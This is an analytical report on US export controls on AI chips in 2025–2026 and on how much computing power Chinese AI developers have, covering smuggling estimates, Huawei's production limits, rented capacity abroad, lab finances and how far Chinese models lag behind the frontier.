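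The rule also makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that a customer's advanced design is not a restricted AI chip. This affects designers in countries to which AI chip exports require a licence, and is meant to stop them from getting such chips made elsewhere. BIS finally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in the same document.

### What the rules were meant to achieve

The government's aims have varied, so a result that meets one aim could fail to meet another. In the 2023 rule, BIS wrote that it wanted to restrict China's access to technology for modernising its military. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had set a broader goal in September 2022, when he argued that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips.

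The January 2026 rule has a more commercial emphasis. BIS wanted to maintain American technological superiority and ensure that exports did not leave American customers short of chips. By that standard, selling China many H200s is acceptable as long as the United States has more and better chips.

In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned to the stricter aim of making it harder for companies in "countries of concern" to use American chips to train advanced models, which could help with weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. The H200 counts towards the limit on renting chips abroad, even though BIS may license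 it for a data centre in China.

Progress towards Sullivan's goal would show up in the gap between the two countries' models. Progress towards the military aim is much harder to assess, because outsiders rarely know which models armed forces use, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one.

### The enforcement debate in late 2026

The November rule came out during an argument in Washington over whether anyone was enforcing the older ones. Much of the argument concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed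 executive, and returned later that month.

At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang testified that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* reports that Huang said Nvidia had complied with the controls, and that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by the company. Both statements could be true even if many chips reached China, because a reseller can break the rules without the manufacturer knowing.

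SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm, believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). If so, enforcement was a bigger problem than the thresholds, since those sales were already illegal. The November rule addresses this most directly through the new licences for Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries. These let BIS check the buyer before the chips leave, instead of having to trace them afterwards.

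Checking remote access is harder. Under the rule, data centres should find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers, but a Chinese developer could rent through a company that hides the connection. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and tighter limits on chip sales. The agency also has to enforce a rule that it says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote.

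Nvidia has already warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Such warnings may lead cautious operators to drop Chinese clients who are still below the threshold. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation from Congress, including a bill on remote access.

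## How much computing power do Chinese developers have, and where does it come from?

Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, or 14% of the 20 million sold worldwide. This is the central estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026), which adds up legal imports, Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. More than a third of the total was rented abroad, so Chinese developers could lose much of it under the November 2026 rule on remote access.

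### Adding up four sources

The figures below are in H100-equivalents.

| Source | Best estimate | 90% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales of each Nvidia and AMD model |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and Epoch AI's data on Huawei |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Simulation based on known cases |
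| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Simulation based on known projects, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** | |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. The truth would lie at either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the range narrows to about 2.2–4.0 million. But the ranges for smuggled and rented chips are partly guesswork, so the wider range may better reflect the uncertainty.

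Nick Corvino checked the total in the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by estimating how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models. He also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two researchers did not share their numbers until both had finished. Corvino admits to a lot of guessing, though, and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

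A Chinese government speech, cited by a reader of the first article, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly an H100's speed at 16-bit precision, so this would be about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's three sources inside China add up to 1.8 million. The closeness of the two totals is some support for them, but only if the speech counted 16-bit operations. If it counted 8-bit operations, its figure would equal only about 800,000 H100s.

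### Why published totals disagree

Estimates differ mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, rented capacity and chips from every Chinese chipmaker except Huawei. ChinaTalk's estimate for legal imports and Huawei chips alone is 1.16 million H100-equivalents, or 5.8% of the world total. The two estimates are close largely because ChinaTalk took many of its figures from Epoch AI, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

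Customs records give a higher share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. The three sources of compute that ChinaTalk counts inside China add up to about 9% of the world total. The 5%, 10% and 14% figures are compatible because Chinese companies legally owned about 5%, China contained about 10%, and Chinese companies could use about 14% once rented chips are included.

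The totals also depend on the unit used. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but their arithmetic is so slow that they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Measured by memory bandwidth, those H20s alone would count as about 1.8 million H100s. China therefore has more capacity for running models than the totals suggest, but not for pre-training them.

The figures are also out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs, or about 70% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. Unless Chinese companies are renting much more computing power than before, their share of the world total has probably fallen since the end of 2025.

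### Legal imports and Beijing's resistance to the H200

Legal imports are the most reliably known part of the total, since Nvidia and AMD are public companies and report their sales. About half of the legally imported compute came from H20s and a quarter from H800s. Most of the rest came from A100s and A800s.

These imports had nearly stopped before Washington allowed sales of the H200. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Washington lifted its H20 ban that month, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

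The same thing seems to have happened with the H200. In March 2026, Huang said Nvidia was starting up H200 production for Chinese customers (photo caption in Gerut, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, 2026). But later that spring, regulators were still holding up shipments while Beijing promoted domestic chips (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*, 2026). ChinaTalk therefore left the pending H200 orders out of its total.

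Nvidia's annual filing described the company as "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data-centre market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The article also reports that Chinese suppliers are under pressure to cover up to 80% of domestic demand. Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. TrendForce, a market research firm, was more cautious and expected Chinese suppliers to win about half of the high-end market in 2026.

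Beijing gives up a lot of compute by withholding its consent to H200 purchases. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. They would also more than double ChinaTalk's total. Sales on that scale were never certain, even with Beijing's consent. US licences are reportedly capped at 75,000 chips per customer, so 40 customers would each have to buy the maximum to reach 3 million.

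Each H200 that a Chinese company buys may be a lost sale for Huawei. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, based on orders it already had. Beijing's policy gives Huawei money and customers to improve its chips, but leaves Chinese developers with less compute in the meantime.

### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smuggling through 2025 totaled 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 50% higher than ChinaTalk's estimate and would be about a third of all the compute in China.

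The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, although the indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China. In the other, press reports suggest that Megaspeed's data centres held about 50,000 fewer chips than the company had imported. Courts have not ruled on most of these allegations, and chips missing in Malaysia may not be in China.

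Epoch AI then had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Its central assumption is that investigators and reporters detect a quarter of it, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. If all the allegations were true, the total would be about 350,000 H100-equivalents at 80% detection and nearly 3 million at 10%. After discounting for false or overstated allegations, this method gives a median of 530,000.

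The second calculation multiplies the number of Chinese resellers by how much each probably sells, and gives 700,000. The two methods roughly agree, but their ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap.

CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, had earlier estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk used that figure as its starting point. The table shows the estimates in thousands of H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets:

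| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103 (13–599) | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | 140 | 312 (176–565) | 452 (194–1,345) |
| Epoch AI | 159 (64–419) | 480 (189–1,289) | 663 (294–1,593) |

The estimates differ mostly in how they account for chip types. Epoch AI converts CNAS's 140,000 chips into only 103,000 H100-equivalents because some were older A100s, while ChinaTalk counted each chip as a full H100. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half the smuggled chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, whose B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. One new case can also change an estimate a lot. The Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

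Trade statistics provide separate evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In September 2026, Epoch AI judged this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, the full $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Adding these to the 660,000 could count some chips twice. Two countries' trade records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as when goods only pass through a port.

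SemiAnalysis's figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts is higher than either median. At OpenAI's ratio of roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range. The SemiAnalysis figure may include chips that arrived in 2026, after the other two estimates end.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also thinks the public record understates the problem. Its study counted only chips named in six months of government records. ChinaTalk's 452,000 therefore seems more likely to be too low than too high.

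Smuggled chips may be less useful than the same number of legally bought chips, because Nvidia doesn't repair them and small lots from many sellers are hard to build into one large cluster.

### Why China can't simply make more chips

Huawei made more than three-quarters of the Chinese compute in ChinaTalk's count, about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, came second with about 70,000. Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller companies supplied the rest.

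Many of these chips contained foreign-made components. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's past output is therefore a poor guide to how many chips China can make on its own.

One limit is the factories that make the processors. US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. So SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, must print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and causes more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects this roughly twofold gap to last through 2030.

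Defects also make large processors expensive. In a simple model, the share of processors without a defect is e^(−D × area), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre. The Ascend 910C contains two processors of about 665 square millimetres each. If D were 0.2, 26% of processors that size would work. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 uses two processors of about 400 square millimetres each, and 45% of processors that size would work. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made them smaller for this reason, giving up some speed.

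The Ascend 950 does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Tom's Hardware places one version of the chip between the H100 and the H200, but also reports that it is 2.8 times as fast as an H20. An H20 is about 15% as fast as an H100, so that version would be only 42% as fast as an H100.

Software reduces the usable performance further. Blablová and Rahman complained in 2025 that Huawei's tools were unstable, and there has been some progress since. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that the chips did some of the training, according to Cunningham in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. But Huawei did not say whether this was pre-training or a much smaller job afterwards.

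### Memory is the tighter limit

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's production more than processors do. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024. The stockpile was enough for 1–2 million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also predicted that memory would become Huawei's bottleneck.

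Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, using whatever memory it can find:

| Chips | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory of a kind that Chinese companies already make in quantity |
| 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM, plus some smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM |
| 80,000 | Other smuggled HBM |

Half the chips therefore cannot have HBM. Huawei designed them for the first stage of inference, when the model processes the user's prompt and speed depends more on arithmetic than on memory.

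Huawei's 1.5 million chips are together equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia is expected to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. Huawei's total is a little under 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% given the uncertainty in both estimates.

If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2028. Its output would be about a million H100-equivalents, slightly more than in 2026, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia's to approach 100 million. The 4% figure includes chips with foreign or slower memory, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1%. If we count only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei's output rises from about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 1% in 2028.

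Epoch AI breaks down Nvidia's lead over this purely Chinese supply as follows:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total computing power | About 200-fold | About 100-fold |

China's memory shortage should ease as CXMT, its largest memory maker, expands. SemiAnalysis expects the company to devote 100,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. But Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, so Huawei will get a shrinking fraction of the computing power that Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory. If the forecast is right, by 2028 China will need better processors almost as much as more memory.

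Huawei could also smuggle in more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI calculates that smuggling in ten times Huawei's expected domestic supply in 2028 would raise Huawei's output to 11% of Nvidia's. That much HBM would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

### The case for faster Chinese growth

Some forecasters expect the memory shortage to end soon. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, predicts that China will become independent in memory in 2027 or 2028, and cites the rapid growth of CXMT's revenue. But revenue is weak evidence of HBM output. The price of a common type of ordinary memory rose more than fivefold in the year to September 2026, so a memory maker could earn far more without producing more HBM.

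In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China starts 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for HBM, so Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents that year. That would be at least 13 times its 2026 output, but still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Huawei hopes to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It plans systems of 8,192 chips joined by fast links, compared with 72 in Nvidia's current racks. These could work well for mixture-of-experts models, whose experts can be spread across many chips. But data travelling between distant parts of such a system would share links with other traffic, and Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how much this slows it down. Bigger systems also don't increase the number of chips Huawei can make.

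The most optimistic forecasts of Chinese computing power are for the 2030s. A contributor to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online discussion, sees a "very serious chance" that China will overtake the United States in compute after 2030. By then, China may have its own advanced lithography machines, and American data centres may be short of electricity while Chinese ones are not. Epoch AI also thinks such machines could arrive after 2030, so this forecast is consistent with its figures for 2028.

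### Capacity rented abroad

Rented capacity is probably the largest of the four sources and the hardest to measure. ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million H100-equivalents depends heavily on one cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle built for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk added ranges for projects used by Alibaba, Tencent and others, then scaled up the total to allow for unreported deals. The four biggest American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese firms.

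King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range of 670,000 to 9 million. The lower figure is the total of what journalists and companies have reported. For the higher figure, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide and subtracted chips sold to China, chips owned by companies that don't rent them out, and chips used by American frontier labs. The remaining 9 million are all the chips Chinese companies could possibly rent, but every other customer in the world rents from the same supply. King thinks the truth is nearer 670,000. That supports ChinaTalk's estimate only a little, since both rely on public reports of the same kinds of deals.

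In one of the better-documented deals, Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s in Japan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. Those chips provide about 37,500 H100-equivalents, or less than 4% of ChinaTalk's estimate for rented capacity. Chinese customers have also reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years.

The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This is unconvincing, because chips in training mostly exchange data with other chips in the same building, and it hardly matters if the engineers are thousands of kilometres away. Chinese rules against sending user data abroad may be a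 bigger obstacle, as one of ChinaTalk's readers suggested.

The remote-access rule could in principle remove almost all of this rented capacity. A data centre needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 758 H100s, and Tencent's deal is roughly 50 times that size. To keep a million H100-equivalents below the threshold, Chinese companies would have to spread them over about 1,350 unconnected data centres. If they lost all their rented capacity and replaced none of it, ChinaTalk's total would fall by 36%, to 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

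The actual loss will probably be smaller. BIS may license some existing data centres, whose owners need a licence by February and could otherwise lose years of contracted income. The exemption for recommendation systems could protect some of what ByteDance rents, and any capacity in American data centres seems to be safe. Some operators may also contest the rule, since Morrison Foerster considers several of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements open to challenge. BIS did not estimate how much computing power the rule would affect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

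### One developer compared with OpenAI

China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents are only about 1.6 times the 1.7 million that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Even if five Chinese developers split all of China's computing power equally, each would have about a third as much as OpenAI.

An actual developer's share is much smaller. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips in January 2025, but about 30,000 of them were probably H20s. Counting each H20 as 15% of an H100, DeepSeek had about 25,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 70 times as many by the end of that year. OpenAI's compute grows about fourfold a year, so in January 2025 it would have had around 435,000, or about 18 times as many as DeepSeek. Amodei described a gap of only two or three times at the time, partly because he counted chips without adjusting for their speed.

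Z.ai's accounts point to a similar scale. The company was spending about $370 million a year on research compute in 2025, enough to rent roughly 21,000 H100s around the clock at $2 an hour each. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have far more, but they also need chips for their cloud customers, shopping sites and social media.

A large training run needs many chips in one place, and the largest American sites are well ahead on this measure too. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. If all of Horinger's chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six months. At 20%, which may be more realistic with Huawei's software, the run would take nearly a year.

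## What holds Chinese developers back most?

Chips are the main limit on China's large technology platforms in late 2026, while its start-ups are short of both chips and money. Know-how is less of a problem, but Chinese engineers have little experience of training very large models on Chinese hardware. This skill is important mainly because they can't buy enough Nvidia chips.

### What Chinese labs earn

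In October 2026, Epoch AI found that six leading Chinese developers together earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, 张's Chinese account of the study, lists annualised revenue of about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, $1 billion each for DeepSeek and Moonshot (the maker of the Kimi models), and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. The ByteDance and Alibaba figures mainly cover sales of access to their models and leave out most of the advertising and cloud business that AI brings in.

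The labs have plenty of users but earn little from each one. ByteDance's Doubao app has about 380 million monthly users. About 6% of MiniMax's app users paid in the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than the roughly 5% who pay for ChatGPT. But direct costs such as running the models used up almost all the apps' revenue, leaving a gross margin of only 4.7%. Low prices are part of the reason. Z.ai charges about 79 yuan ($12) for a chatbot subscription, while the cheapest ChatGPT Plus plan costs $20.

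Chinese labs also give up income when they publish their models' weights, since anyone can then run the models and sell access. On 26 August, Z.ai offered its GLM-5.3 Flash model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and published the weights. A day later, twelve competitors were selling the same model. Within 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's OpenRouter traffic had dropped from 88% to 22%. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

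The table combines these revenues with the research firm Rhodium Group's estimates of gross margins, as reported in 鞭牛士's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The margins come from earlier in 2026, so the last column is approximate.

| Company | Annualised revenue | Gross margin | Left for research and other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 65% | $42 billion |
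| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | 26% | $0.5 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion | 45% | $0.45 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 18% | $0.14 billion |

Z.ai's $0.5 billion is only a little more than the $370 million a year it was spending on research compute in 2025. Its revenue grew about twentyfold between January and August 2026, but it still can't pay for a much larger research programme out of sales.

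### Where the investment comes from

Investors have made up much of the difference for the best-known start-ups. MiniMax and Z.ai made strong debuts on the Hong Kong stock market in January 2026 (The Standard, *Dazzling Chinese AI debuts mask growing pains*). Z.ai had revenue of $106 million in 2025, yet its market value at times exceeded $127 billion, according to Fortune (July 2026). Its shares then fell 40% in two days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.

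Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026. Investors valued Z.ai at 46 times its annualised revenue, Moonshot at 50 and DeepSeek at 163, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. Relative to their sales, the leading Chinese start-ups therefore find it easier to raise money than the American labs do. But they are still poor in absolute terms, since $27 billion would cover Anthropic's compute for only about eight months at its third-quarter rate.

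The large platforms can pay for AI out of shopping, games and advertising. Alibaba's capital spending rose 60% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion). Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) that quarter and expects to keep spending near its peak through 2027. An industry expert quoted in *调查｜国产算力 涉过那条河* (孔海丽, 2026) puts ByteDance's capital spending for the year at about 450 billion yuan ($67 billion). That is more than Anthropic's annual rate of spending on compute, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because ByteDance's covers its whole business and includes equipment that lasts for years.

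Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese companies will invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. American companies will invest around $800 billion. Rhodium argues that money, as well as chips, limits Chinese investment. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Weak consumer spending in China also hurts the businesses that pay for their AI. Tencent has reportedly decided to cut some loss-making units to buy more chips next year.

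Government money does little to help the labs directly. State funds and related bodies supply about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI, but they concentrate on hardware. State investors provide 47% of the money for chips and servers, and banks, most of them state-owned, provide another 14%. Rhodium expects that even a more aggressive state programme would favour chipmakers over frontier labs.

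### Evidence of a chip shortage

In 2025 Tencent had money for AI chips but could not buy enough of them. Its capital spending fell during the year, which Rhodium attributes to difficulty in obtaining the chips. Alibaba had more alternatives, since it designs its own chips and has better access to data centres abroad. When supplies improved in 2026, Tencent's capital spending rose to more than six times the year-earlier figure in the third quarter. Higher chip prices explain some of the increase, but a company that had been short of money could hardly have raised its spending so fast.

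The improvement may not last. Nvidia began delivering H200s to China in August 2026, according to Rhodium. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" them by mid-November.

Prices also suggest that chips are especially scarce in China. In November, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost more than 20 million yuan ($3 million) there, five times as much as in January, and buyers still couldn't count on getting one, according to *国产大模型的黄仁勋变量* (李炤锋, 2026). Outside China, chip rents rose only about 30% between January and May. The two figures measure different things over different periods, but a worldwide shortage alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold increase.

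At such prices, a shortage of chips becomes a shortage of money. The four start-ups raised 179 billion yuan, which would buy about 72,000 B300s at 20 million yuan a server. Those chips would have the computing power of roughly 160,000 H100s, less than a tenth of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. At January's prices, the same money would have bought five times as many B300s.

Some labs have had to turn customers away. *WAIC观察｜模型越大算力越紧，国产AI集体死磕“利用率”* (吕, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers two days after the start of a big AI conference in July 2026, because demand for Kimi K3 had nearly exhausted its computing capacity. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, had earlier told staff that the company would spend more than half of the money it raised on chips. *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (财新网, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's chat users began to run into limits on 15 November,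 and also describes a slowdown in new models from Chinese labs. DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its compute for training, which leaves relatively little for users.

A sudden rise in demand can leave any lab short of computing power, as it did Anthropic in the spring, but Anthropic could rent another company's data centre. Under the November export rule, a Chinese lab could not legally do that abroad unless the data centre had a US licence.

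### What company leaders and researchers say

DeepSeek's founder called chips the main problem in 2024, and executives at larger companies now say similar things. On 18 November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the new US rule "sets everyone back in China" and that the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train (Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). He said less advanced computing power was available whether a company rented or built capacity abroad (郑 (2026), in *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*).

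Tencent did not expect the same trouble with inference. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, saw no effect on the cloud business because Chinese chips could run its efficient models well. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects computing power to stay scarce for another two years and thinks the new rule could slow Alibaba's cloud growth from 53% to 30–45%.

These executives have reasons to emphasise chips. It is easier to blame Washington for a late model than to blame their own researchers, and complaining about shortages may help them win subsidies from Beijing. Wu, however, also has a reason to praise Alibaba's own chips, since the company plans to list its chip division, T-Head, on the stock market. He describes the chips as "already capable" of supporting very large training runs. Lau's warning deserves more weight than a general complaint, because a delayed model is bad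 news for Tencent's shareholders.

Researchers who spoke anonymously to 李炤锋 in November gave a more mixed picture. One at a large platform could use more than a thousand chips at peak times but thought ten times as many might still be too few for big experiments. Two others at large companies said their teams had enough chips for now, although one had recently had fewer of Nvidia's newest chips. A researcher at an independent lab sometimes spent half a day securing one or two servers for an experiment. That lab could still train its next model by putting all its chips into one run, but if the run failed, the whole programme would be set back.

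The shortage is worse for start-ups than for the platforms because start-ups mostly rent their chips, so higher rents reduce what they can train even when chips are available. An investor told 李炤锋 that finding chips should now come before hiring a team or raising money.

### Researchers and original methods

China does not lack trained people. It produces one and a half to two times as many PhDs in fields relevant to AI as the United States, and AI engineers in China earn about $57,000 a year, Fortune (2026) reported in June. A Chinese lab can therefore hire several engineers for the salary of one American engineer. But most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay there, so Chinese labs can recruit fewer of the best people than the number of graduates suggests.

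Experience may be scarcer. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) compares advertisements from six Chinese developers with those from four American ones. The American labs asked for 5.5 years of experience on average and the Chinese labs for 1.6, or 3.4 counting only the Chinese advertisements that gave a number. The difference may reflect a choice rather than a shortage. The Chinese government encourages companies to recruit on campus, and Liang Wenfeng says DeepSeek hires "on ability, not experience".

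Chinese labs have also developed important methods. Epoch AI singles out DeepSeek's compressed attention memory and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has a model answer the same question several times and rewards the answers that beat the group's average, which removes the need for a second model to judge how well the first is doing. For Kimi K3, Moonshot improved its training methods and data enough to use compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as it had for K2. These advances make a general lack of skill an unlikely explanation for the lag, though they don't prove that Chinese researchers are as good on average as those at OpenAI or Anthropic.

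### The cost of leaving Nvidia's software

The clearest gap in know-how is in programming Chinese chips. Developers have spent years learning CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and have built their training software around it. Chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers need different low-level code, so a lab that buys several brands has to adapt and tune its software for each one. Z.ai took over a compiler company, 中科加禾, in the first half of 2026 partly to reduce this repeated work.

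Wu and colleagues' best guess in June was that Chinese labs often used domestic chips for inference but rarely to pre-train large models. In job advertisements, ByteDance sought an engineer to speed up its main inference system with CUDA, but also people with experience of Huawei and Cambricon chips. Z.ai had trained an image generator entirely on Chinese chips, but with 16 billion parameters it was probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the company's largest models.

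Meituan, best known for food delivery, soon provided a much larger example by training LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, entirely on Chinese processors. The model matched American models from February 2026, so developers can now train a model not far behind the frontier on Chinese hardware.

Efficiency is still a problem for developers using Huawei's chips. In post-training models with a trillion parameters, the Ascend 910C reaches 30–35% of its rated speed, compared with 40–50% for the H100, according to *没有英伟达，大模型也能跑？* (张贝贝, 2026). At the midpoints of those ranges, the Huawei chip does about 28% less work for the same rated computing power. The 910C's rated speed is also lower, and the 28% doesn't include the engineers' time.

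Switching to domestic chips should get easier as labs learn from each other. A researcher at a large platform told 李炤锋 that once one team had trained a large model on domestic chips, others would find it easier. Export controls caused much of this problem, because a lab with plenty of Nvidia chips would have little reason to switch. Better software can't make up for chips that factories haven't produced yet. T-Head, for example, doesn't expect to increase production substantially until 2027 or 2028.

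### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates from the past year put the lag at three to seven months. They cover different groups of models and different tasks, so differences between rows of the table don't necessarily reflect a trend.

| Date | Models compared with the frontier | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open-weight | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Open-weight | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
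| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks, UK government | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | Chinese, after Kimi K3 | One researcher's judgement | 3–5 months |
| August 2026 | Chinese | Epoch AI comparison | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Open-weight | Cyber tasks, Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

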